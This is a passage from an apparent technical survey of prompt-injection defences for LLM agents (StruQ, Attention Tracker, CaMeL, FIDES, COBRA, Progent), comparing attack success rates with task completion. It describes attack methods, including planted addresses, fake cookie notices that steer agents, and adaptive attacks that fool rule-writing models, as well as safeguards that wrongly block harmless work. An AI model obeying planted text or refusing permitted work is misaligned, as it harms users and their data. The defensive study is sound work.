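In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested StruQ with a variety of user tasks and injected tasks. StruQ's developers had tested it mainly with one injected instruction, to print a set phrase. They reported a score of 0.04 for an optimised attack, where 1 means the model fully carries out the attacker's task. In the retest, the same kind of attack scored 0.80, and 1.00 when adapted to StruQ. Most of the original underestimate therefore came from testing too narrow a goal, though the optimised attacks covered only 50 cases.

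The developers had also missed a drop in performance. They had compared answers from StruQ and a related defence, SecAlign, with those of a much older model and found no loss of quality. Jia and colleagues measured performance on ordinary language tasks, where the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its instruction hierarchy. A hand-written attack that combined several known tricks scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary tasks from the same benchmarks, so it carried out the attacker's tasks about as well as ordinary ones.

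A defence that passes an adaptive test may still be unsafe. Nasr and colleagues point out that passing shows only that the testers failed to break the defence, and that somebody else may succeed later.

### A detector with a perfect score

Jia and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, which looks for a shift in the model's attention from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its developers evaluated it by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one. Its AUC was a perfect 1.00 on both benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used, but it still missed 69 percent of the attacks on the harder one.

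The two figures are compatible because AUC measures ranking, while a working detector needs a threshold. If clean texts get suspicion scores between 1 and 3 and poisoned ones between 4 and 8, the ranking is perfect, but a detector that flags only scores of 7 or more will miss most of the attacks. Someone has to choose the threshold before seeing the texts the detector will check, and a threshold that works well for one collection may work badly for another.

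These misses occurred against a known attack. When Jia and colleagues optimised the injected text to evade Attention Tracker, the detector missed every attack on the harder benchmark and up to 96 percent on the easier one, where it had previously missed none. Every text that evaded it also made the model do the attacker's task. The researchers used a small open model and had full access to its internals, which an attacker on a commercial service would not normally have.

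### Repeated tries

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred, according to the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the success rate for one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts.

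The formula overshoots because it treats all scenarios as equally hard. If attacks never succeed in 37 percent of the scenarios and each attempt at the remaining 63 percent has a 7.5 percent chance, the average success rate after one attempt is 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7 percent. After ten attempts it is 0.63 × (1 − 0.925<sup>10</sup>), or about 34 percent, and after a hundred it is 63 percent. This model nearly reproduces all three measurements, but the scenarios need not fall into two such groups, since any spread in difficulty makes the formula overshoot. Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, so the differences between scenarios must have been large enough to outweigh it.

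The average of 4.7 percent is misleading to a defender in both directions, because some scenarios may be safe from this attacker however many times it tries, while others are almost certain to fail within a hundred tries. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar in their search attack, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

Later models show the same effect, with different success rates. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The formula gives a 98 percent chance of success after 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent after 200. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

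Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives 9.5 percent for a rate of exactly 0.1 percent and about 6 percent for 0.06, which rounds to 0.1, so rounding alone could explain the difference. These figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, whereas Opus 4.5 was measured on a coding test. The fall from 63 percent to 6 therefore reflects both a better model and a different test.

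A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who does not care which victim is hit. Someone who sends a text to 100,000 assistants, each with a 0.1 percent chance of obeying it, can expect about 100 successes, even if the attempts are not independent.

### Newer models

The models in Nasr and colleagues' experiments date from 2025, and their successors resist injection much better. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind's training against attacks had already helped that year to cut one adaptive attack's success rate in an email scenario from 99.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 percent on Gemini 2.5.

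Anthropic's models improved far more in early 2026. The figures below come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview. Computer use means the model operates a computer through its screen, and browser use means it works on web pages.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
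| Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.39–0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The ranges cover two reasoning modes. The 0.68 percent for Mythos Preview is one success in 148 cases. Even if there had been no successes in those 148 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports an adaptive attack success rate in coding of 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If the percentages are averages over attempts, an attacker would eventually succeed in a higher percentage of scenarios.

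Progress has not been steady. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use, so it was apparently worse than the earlier Mythos on coding. However, it got the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use, and that its largest agent safety gain was in injection resistance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November, so the April figures are several releases old.

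TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through chat, and a higher one when it came through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks reach agents.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to resist the attacks in nearly every existing benchmark. The security vendor PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against the model. *FrontierBreach* uses long, realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is right, the model's clean record on other benchmarks did not mean it was immune.

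Human attackers also still succeed. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition at Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. The agents were built on 13 leading models, and the attackers succeeded against all of them.

### The case for guardrails

The gains in the newer models are the best argument for guardrails, since training is a guardrail. They also weaken any prediction based on the twelve defences alone. Most of those defences were added to models that could hardly resist injection on their own, and the choice of model sometimes mattered more than the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini with no defence stopped more search attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defence except PIGuard. Developers today can get more protection from their choice of model than most of the published defences offered in 2025, without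 giving up useful tools.

Guardrails can also judge content, which a permission check cannot. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a model summarises product reviews, and a hostile reviewer plants text that makes it report that the product is very bad. As with the planted hotel listing, the attack involves no access that a permission check could block. Only a person or model that reads the reviews for meaning can notice that the summary does not match them.

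In other cases a hard limit would stop the work. A coding agent may need to run commands whose effects nobody can list in advance. Anthropic argues that where limits on the environment are unavailable, defences in the model have to make up for them. Its coding product has an automatic mode to do this, which catches about 83 percent of overeager actions before they run. About one in six still gets through, so the mode reduces accidents but does not limit how much damage they can do.

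Even a classifier that eventually fails can make an attack slower and easier to notice. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro tests, the four classifiers raised the median number of tries before the first success from 13 to between 21 and 46. If an organisation logs suspicious tool calls, as the NCSC advises, each extra failed try gives it another chance to spot the attacker. Nasr and colleagues call classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they found that adding more did not solve the problem because the adaptive attacks got past several at once.

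### False alarms

A guardrail can also flag harmless text, which limits how strict it can be. Suppose that one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of injections but also flags 1 percent of clean mail. For every 10,000 emails, it flags about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged emails carries an injection. Jia and colleagues warn that people who face frequent false alarms may eventually abandon the detector.

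Neither of two tested versions of PromptGuard combined few false alarms with good detection, although the tests used different benchmarks. Jia and colleagues found that the version Meta released in 2024 caught every attack in their basic test but also flagged 89 percent of the clean texts on one benchmark and 84 percent on the other. Nasr and colleagues used a later version, which hardly reduced the agent's utility but also did little to stop AgentDojo's supplied attack. The attack's success rate fell from 30 to 26 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed at 35 percent on the open model Llama 3.3.

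In some AgentDojo cases, Protect AI's detector wrongly classified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues had to exclude those cases because the text no longer contained the secret.

Misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests rather than injections, also interfere with legitimate work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered its cybersecurity safeguards. The model's training seems to cause less of this interference, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

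When Fable's safeguards intervene, they can pass the task to a different model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 happened on that fallback model. An organisation that relies on a model's resistance to attack therefore also needs to know how well the fallback resists, and how often false alarms will send work to it.

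## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests, records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide which tool calls to allow. Microsoft's FIDES does the same. Both are designed on the assumption that a model may obey planted text, and neither tries to recognise it. They build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

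### The dual-model pattern and its gap

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

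If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it but returns only a variable name, VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model requests that. An email containing an instruction to empty the mailbox therefore reaches only a model that cannot delete anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output back to the privileged model only if it is a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check this.

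Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if one programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model.

It also had a gap. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, describes it with an example that Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and anyone who has planted text in them can make it return a different address. The assistant then carries out the same plan but sends the document to the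 attacker.

### How CaMeL handles Bob's document

CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter that tracks data. The request to send Bob's document goes through four stages:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
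2. The interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the notes, it attaches tags, which the paper calls capabilities, that record the source of the text and who may read it.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires an answer in the format of an email address. The answer inherits the tags of the notes because it derives from them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against the tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions.

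Suppose the notes contain a planted address. The address is valid, so it passes the format check, and the program reaches the step that sends the document. The email policy allows only trusted recipients. This address came from the notes and is not among the user's approved contacts, so the interpreter either refuses to send the document or asks the user first. A policy on who may read the document could also block the email. If only the user and Bob may read it, the interpreter cannot send it to anyone else.

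The tag alone does not expose the attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes and carries the same tag. The policy needs other information, such as a contact list or the document's access settings, to distinguish the real address from the attacker's. If Bob is a new contact who has no access to the file yet, an honest request leads to the same refusal or question as an attack. An attacker could also plant a different document name, and the assistant might then send Bob the wrong file, as long as he is allowed to read it.

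The split helps protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then sees the request but not the notes.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The seven-point loss is small compared with the protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies injections that spread from one agent to another, rates CaMeL much more secure on AgentDojo than the tool filter, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. However, in later tests on more realistic tasks, CaMeL also blocked legitimate work.

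### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. Text the agent reads cannot make it perform a tool call that is not in the program, and a value can reach a tool only if the policy allows values with those tags to go there. Both parts assume that the user's request is trustworthy, the tags are right, and the interpreter has no bugs. A policy that allows too much weakens the second part.

CaMeL does not try to prevent misleading text, whether a false summary or forged data with no instruction in it.

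Another exclusion is side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from a system's behaviour without receiving the secret itself. Suppose a program loads a public web page once for every unpaid invoice in a private file. The requests contain no private data, but the page's owner can count them to learn the number of invoices. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL team demonstrated this kind of indirect leak against its own system. It also demonstrated one in which the attacker triggers an error and learns something about the data from whether the program continues. The team also discussed timing leaks, which its implementation reduces.

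Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison is nervous about any scheme that expects this of users, and says he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permissions system after two decades in application security. When the policies don't settle a case, CaMeL asks the user, who may have grown tired of checking. Even careful people slip, and Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

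### FIDES: labels in the agent's loop

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before the agent reads anything. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read the data.

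When the agent combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES does not try to work out which parts of its context a model used, so it gives each output the combined label of the whole context.

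Software checks the labels just before a tool call. One rule permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. Another permits the agent to send data only to people allowed to read it. An injection can still make the agent send a message under the second rule, but the rule limits who can receive private data. An organisation can also adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

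With labels alone, the agent could do little after opening a stranger's email, because its whole context would become untrusted. FIDES therefore hides any field in a tool's result that would make the context less trusted, storing its value and showing the model a variable name instead. The model still sees the other fields. It can pass the hidden value to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted, and the checks then block consequential actions.

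Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model fetches the emails but receives only variable names. It has a quarantined model give a yes-or-no answer on whether there is a meeting request, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another hidden variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

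A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *k* options at most log₂ *k* bits. That is too little to hold a new instruction, so a policy can let the main model act on such an answer while treating free text as untrusted. The sender can still force a "yes" and choose the details of the event.

FIDES has a formal secrecy guarantee called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the agent's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, so they look identical to an outsider. If *g* is the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made, explicit secrecy requires that *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also look identical to the outsider, which means those calls did not copy a secret to a public place. The definition does not cover the agent's choice of calls, which may depend on a secret, so the unpaid invoices would leak here too. Costa and colleagues could have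 used a stricter definition, but it would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 20 times against the tool filter, 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, and never with the checks on. Hiding values prevented most of the attacks, but the model sometimes opened a hidden value and followed the instructions inside, and then only the checks prevented the resulting action.

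The count of zero depends partly on what the team counted as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. The team inspected the recorded successes by hand and discounted those in which the software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed some text without changing what the agent did. The last two kinds can still harm a user, although the policies were never meant to prevent them.

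The next table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column shows how many tasks require the agent to see data before choosing its next step.

| Workplace | No defence | Labels and checks | FIDES | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
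| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed an average of 50 percent of the tasks across the four workplaces, while the undefended agent completed 84 percent. This loss was much larger than CaMeL's. Part of it came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of its context. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Other failures were intended. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

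The test left out the restricted yes-or-no answers because the team found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so it provides no evidence on how well the calendar method works.

Microsoft has published the code for FIDES, but its researchers say commercial agents rely on human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, which can read without asking but needs the user to approve other tool calls.

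### Misplaced trust labels

CaMeL and FIDES both depend on the first labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at assigning them, because an organisation has to decide which header, passage or upstream agent to trust.

Costa and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their FIDES test by labelling a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks by construction. An organisation does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use. It could treat all outside data as untrusted, but the agent would then complete fewer tasks.

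Secrecy labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. In that case the label is too strict and blocks a harmless message. A label that is too loose lets data leak undetected.

Missing labels are also a risk. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The opposite default would be safer, since a forgotten label would then block a task, and someone would probably notice. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the classifier would get a trusted label, and every later check would accept the document.

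### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is data-independent, but completing everything on today's to-do list isn't, because the agent has to read the list to find out which tools it needs. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks focus on tasks fully specified by the user's prompt, which makes defences that stop what the agent reads from influencing its actions look better than they are.

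CaMeL can handle some of the dependent tasks by putting branches in its program, but the planner has to write each branch in advance, and no planner can cover every item that might appear on a to-do list.

Microsoft's researchers and others have responded by asking what narrower agents can do safely. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a rule close to Biba's: untrusted input that an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

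- An action selector matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
- A plan-then-execute agent fixes its tool calls before it reads anything. If the user wants the day's schedule sent to a manager, text in the calendar cannot add a recipient, but it can change what the email says.
- A map-reduce agent has a separate model without tools read each document and return something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats other files.
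- The dual-model pattern is Willison's.
- A code-then-execute agent writes a program first, as CaMeL does.
- Context minimisation removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so that a customer who tries to talk a chatbot into a discount cannot influence the quote.

Each design rules out some tasks. A customer-service bot that only needs to find orders and point to settings pages can still do most of its job as an action selector. A coding agent would lose much more of its usefulness, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that only one of the six designs, the dual-model pattern, was applicable to it. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while relying on the current class of language models. Most businesses could accept these limits for routine work, since they already know which few actions it requires.

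Kolluri and colleagues object that the usual comparison exaggerates how much label checks reduce task completion. Researchers count a task as failed when a label check blocks it, but compare the result with an undefended agent that acts freely, as though a user had approved every action. Real products often ask for approval. Kolluri's team therefore required agents to ask before any consequential action that a label check could not clear, and measured how many tasks they completed without asking. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent without labels completed 24.3 percent of tasks this way, one with labels 35.5 percent, and FIDES 50.1 percent.

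Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent. It builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to endorse data instead of approving individual actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent does all ten without further questions.

This is a good argument for labels in products that would otherwise ask the user to approve every action, but a weaker one where the developer already lets the agent act without approval. Endorsement is also risky because it covers the whole email, including any planted item the user overlooks. Ten separate approvals would at least show that item as an action. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would catch such attacks and left the design of the approval screen to future work.

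### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, which seem a poor fit for a plan written in advance. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with branches for expected situations, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model checks whether the description matches the expected situation, and the interpreter chooses which path to follow based on the answer.

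CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while those for screens average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. About half of each program is fallbacks that do not run.

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The small vision model UI-TARS completed 60 of the 339 automatically graded tasks by itself. When a stronger model planned for it in isolation, UI-TARS completed 51 tasks with one plan per task, and 77 if a task counted as completed when any of three plans worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks undefended. The isolated version completed 31 of those with one plan, and 62 if any of five plans could work. The figures for multiple plans assume that something can pick out the plan that works.

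Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES. Their version completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. FIDES used more tokens because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

Both adaptations left out the data policies. A policy can judge a call to send an email, but it is harder to judge a click at a certain point on the screen, which might open a preview or submit a payment. Without the policies, only the first part of CaMeL's guarantee remained, and an attacker could influence which branch of the plan the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, so the agent follows its planned routine for such notices and ends up on the attacker's site. The attack works because the plan relies on what the vision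 model reports. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second vision model did not reliably stop it.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, restored the missing check by moving it from the click to the network request that the click causes. Their system, COBRA, gives each branch a list of the sites, operations and values it may use. A proxy outside the models blocks any request that does not match the current branch. In 74 test cases, branch steering succeeded 87.8 percent of the time against the adapted CaMeL and 90.5 percent against an ordinary agent. COBRA stopped all the attacks in the full set of 199. The researchers built this benchmark around COBRA's own components, so it shows that each component works but is not an independent test. On four outside benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

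COBRA can set more precise limits when it has a description of a website's operations. It can then permit a comment, for example, and block a change to the access keys. Without a description, it can only permit or block the whole site, and in one test all 14 attacks that misused another operation on an approved site succeeded. A language model writes the limits, and it got them right in 28 of the 30 cases checked. In one of the other two, the limits were too strict, and in the other they were loose enough to allow an unauthorised operation.

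Some actions never reach the proxy. A mail program may send messages over another protocol, and a desktop application may write directly to disk. COBRA also cannot enforce a spending limit if the request contains only item numbers and the price appears only on the screen, where an advertisement may show a false price.

Agents still complete considerably fewer tasks with the defence than without it when the same model is used in both cases. Sonnet-5 completed 51.0 percent of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8 percent when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

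Requests like the one about Bob remain difficult. Zingrillo and colleagues tested 11 tasks in which the request lacked a value that COBRA needed, such as a delivery address, and COBRA asked for it each time. It completed 10 of the 11 tasks when a simulated user typed in the value, but none when the user told it to use the record on file, even though nobody had tampered with the record.

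## Progent and separated agents: permission checks on tool calls

A developer who adopts CaMeL or FIDES has to rebuild the agent around a new interpreter or planner. Progent, from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara, leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call before it runs. Ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of rules. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent does not track where an argument came from.

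*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to add the permission check. A developer can wrap the agent's tools with a software library in a few lines of code. A user of a finished product can instead route its traffic through a proxy, without changing the product's code. The proxy checks only calls to tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, so it misses the product's built-in tools.

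### One rule and two payments

A Progent rule has five parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, a fallback for blocked calls, and a priority. In slightly simplified notation, a rule for a banking assistant might look like this, where LANDLORD stands for an account number:

```
allow send_money
  when recipient == LANDLORD and amount <= 1000
  fallback return "Payment not allowed. Continue with the user's task."
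  priority 1
```

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent, and a letter in the user's files gives the amount as £950. The agent reads the letter and produces a call to `send_money` with the landlord's account and 950 as arguments. Progent sorts the rules for `send_money` by priority, putting "forbid" ahead of "allow" when priorities are equal, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. Both conditions hold here, so the payment goes through.

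Suppose someone has planted text in another file, and the model obeys it by producing a call that sends £950 to the attacker's account. The call fails the recipient condition, so Progent blocks it, as it does any call that no rule allows. The agent receives the fallback message and can go on to pay the rent. A rule can also end the run or prompt the user for a decision.

Most of the protection here comes from the conditions on arguments. AgentDojo's tool filter allows or removes whole tools, so it would have had to keep `send_money` for this task, and the payment to the attacker would have gone through.

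### Rules written by a model

Some rules apply to every task. An assistant for medical records never needs to delete the database, so its developer can write a rule against that once, by hand. The rent rule applies to only one request. If people had to write such a rule for every request, using an agent would save them little work, so Progent can have a language model write these rules.

The model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. It can revise them as the agent works. For example, if the agent has to look up a company's account number, the model can then restrict payments to that number. It can also loosen the rules. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to someone's blog and needs permission to open it.

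These revisions are Progent's weak point. The check itself is deterministic, but the rules it enforces now depend on the judgement of a model that reads tool results an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the model to relax the rules. If planted text leads the model to allow payments to a new account, the attacker's payment will pass the check.

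Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. Before the model receives a tool call's result, it determines whether the call could justify revising the rules. Then a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the revised rules with the existing ones. Revisions that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, while those that expand them need approval. Only 6 percent of revisions expanded permissions, so a user would have few approval requests to answer.

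In the main tests, the team approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Progent still cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark in which the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's set, it cut attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, but hand-written rules stopped these too.

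The AgentDojo rate also fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. However, the team assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, and real users may be less careful.

The team also attacked the revision step directly, once with a tool that generates and refines attacks automatically. These attacks succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

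A model can write bad rules even when nobody is attacking it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested model-written rules for conventional access control. When a model wrote each policy in a single attempt, 62.5 percent of the policies meant to deny an action were wrong, for example because they never prohibited the action. Another recurring mistake was replacing a particular person with a role, so that a rule for "the assigned nurse" let in every nurse. Such rules are valid code, so a syntax check does not catch them.

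Models also write rules that are too strict. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn customer-service policies into rules for tool calls. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model's rule blocked every tool until then, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool. The team wrote ordinary code that compared the rules with the tools' descriptions and repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent for a retailer. This check finds rules that cannot work as written, but it can miss rules that are too permissive. In a later test, one attack succeeded because a rule was weaker than the policy behind it.

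### Tests by other teams

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a re-test of Progent. They work at LaunchSafe, which sells agent-security tools based on the same approach. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran the test three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces.

Attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time on average without a defence and 4.2 percent with Progent. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the attacker's action as a harmless step with prior approval, so that the rule-writing model would permit it, but it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, because a model wrote the rules and reconsidered them after each tool call.

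This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attacks. The attack used one hand-written template, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search tried up to 800 texts per case. The template also had to work on both the rule writer and the agent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the harmless framing meant for the rule writer made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack's low success rate may reflect a poor attack.

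The agent was also weak. No attack in the office suite succeeded, even without defenses, which lowers every average. Without that suite, the three rates are about 39, 6 and 4 percent. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks and attacks, so they don't show how other attacks would perform. Narisetty and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reach the goal through actions the rules already allowed, which they name as their next study.

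Two other teams have tested Progent. Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used 60 open-ended tasks of their own, all of which require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. The table shows each measure without and with Progent. The task completion figures are from runs without an attack, except in Narisetty and colleagues' test.

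| Test | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo sample | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |

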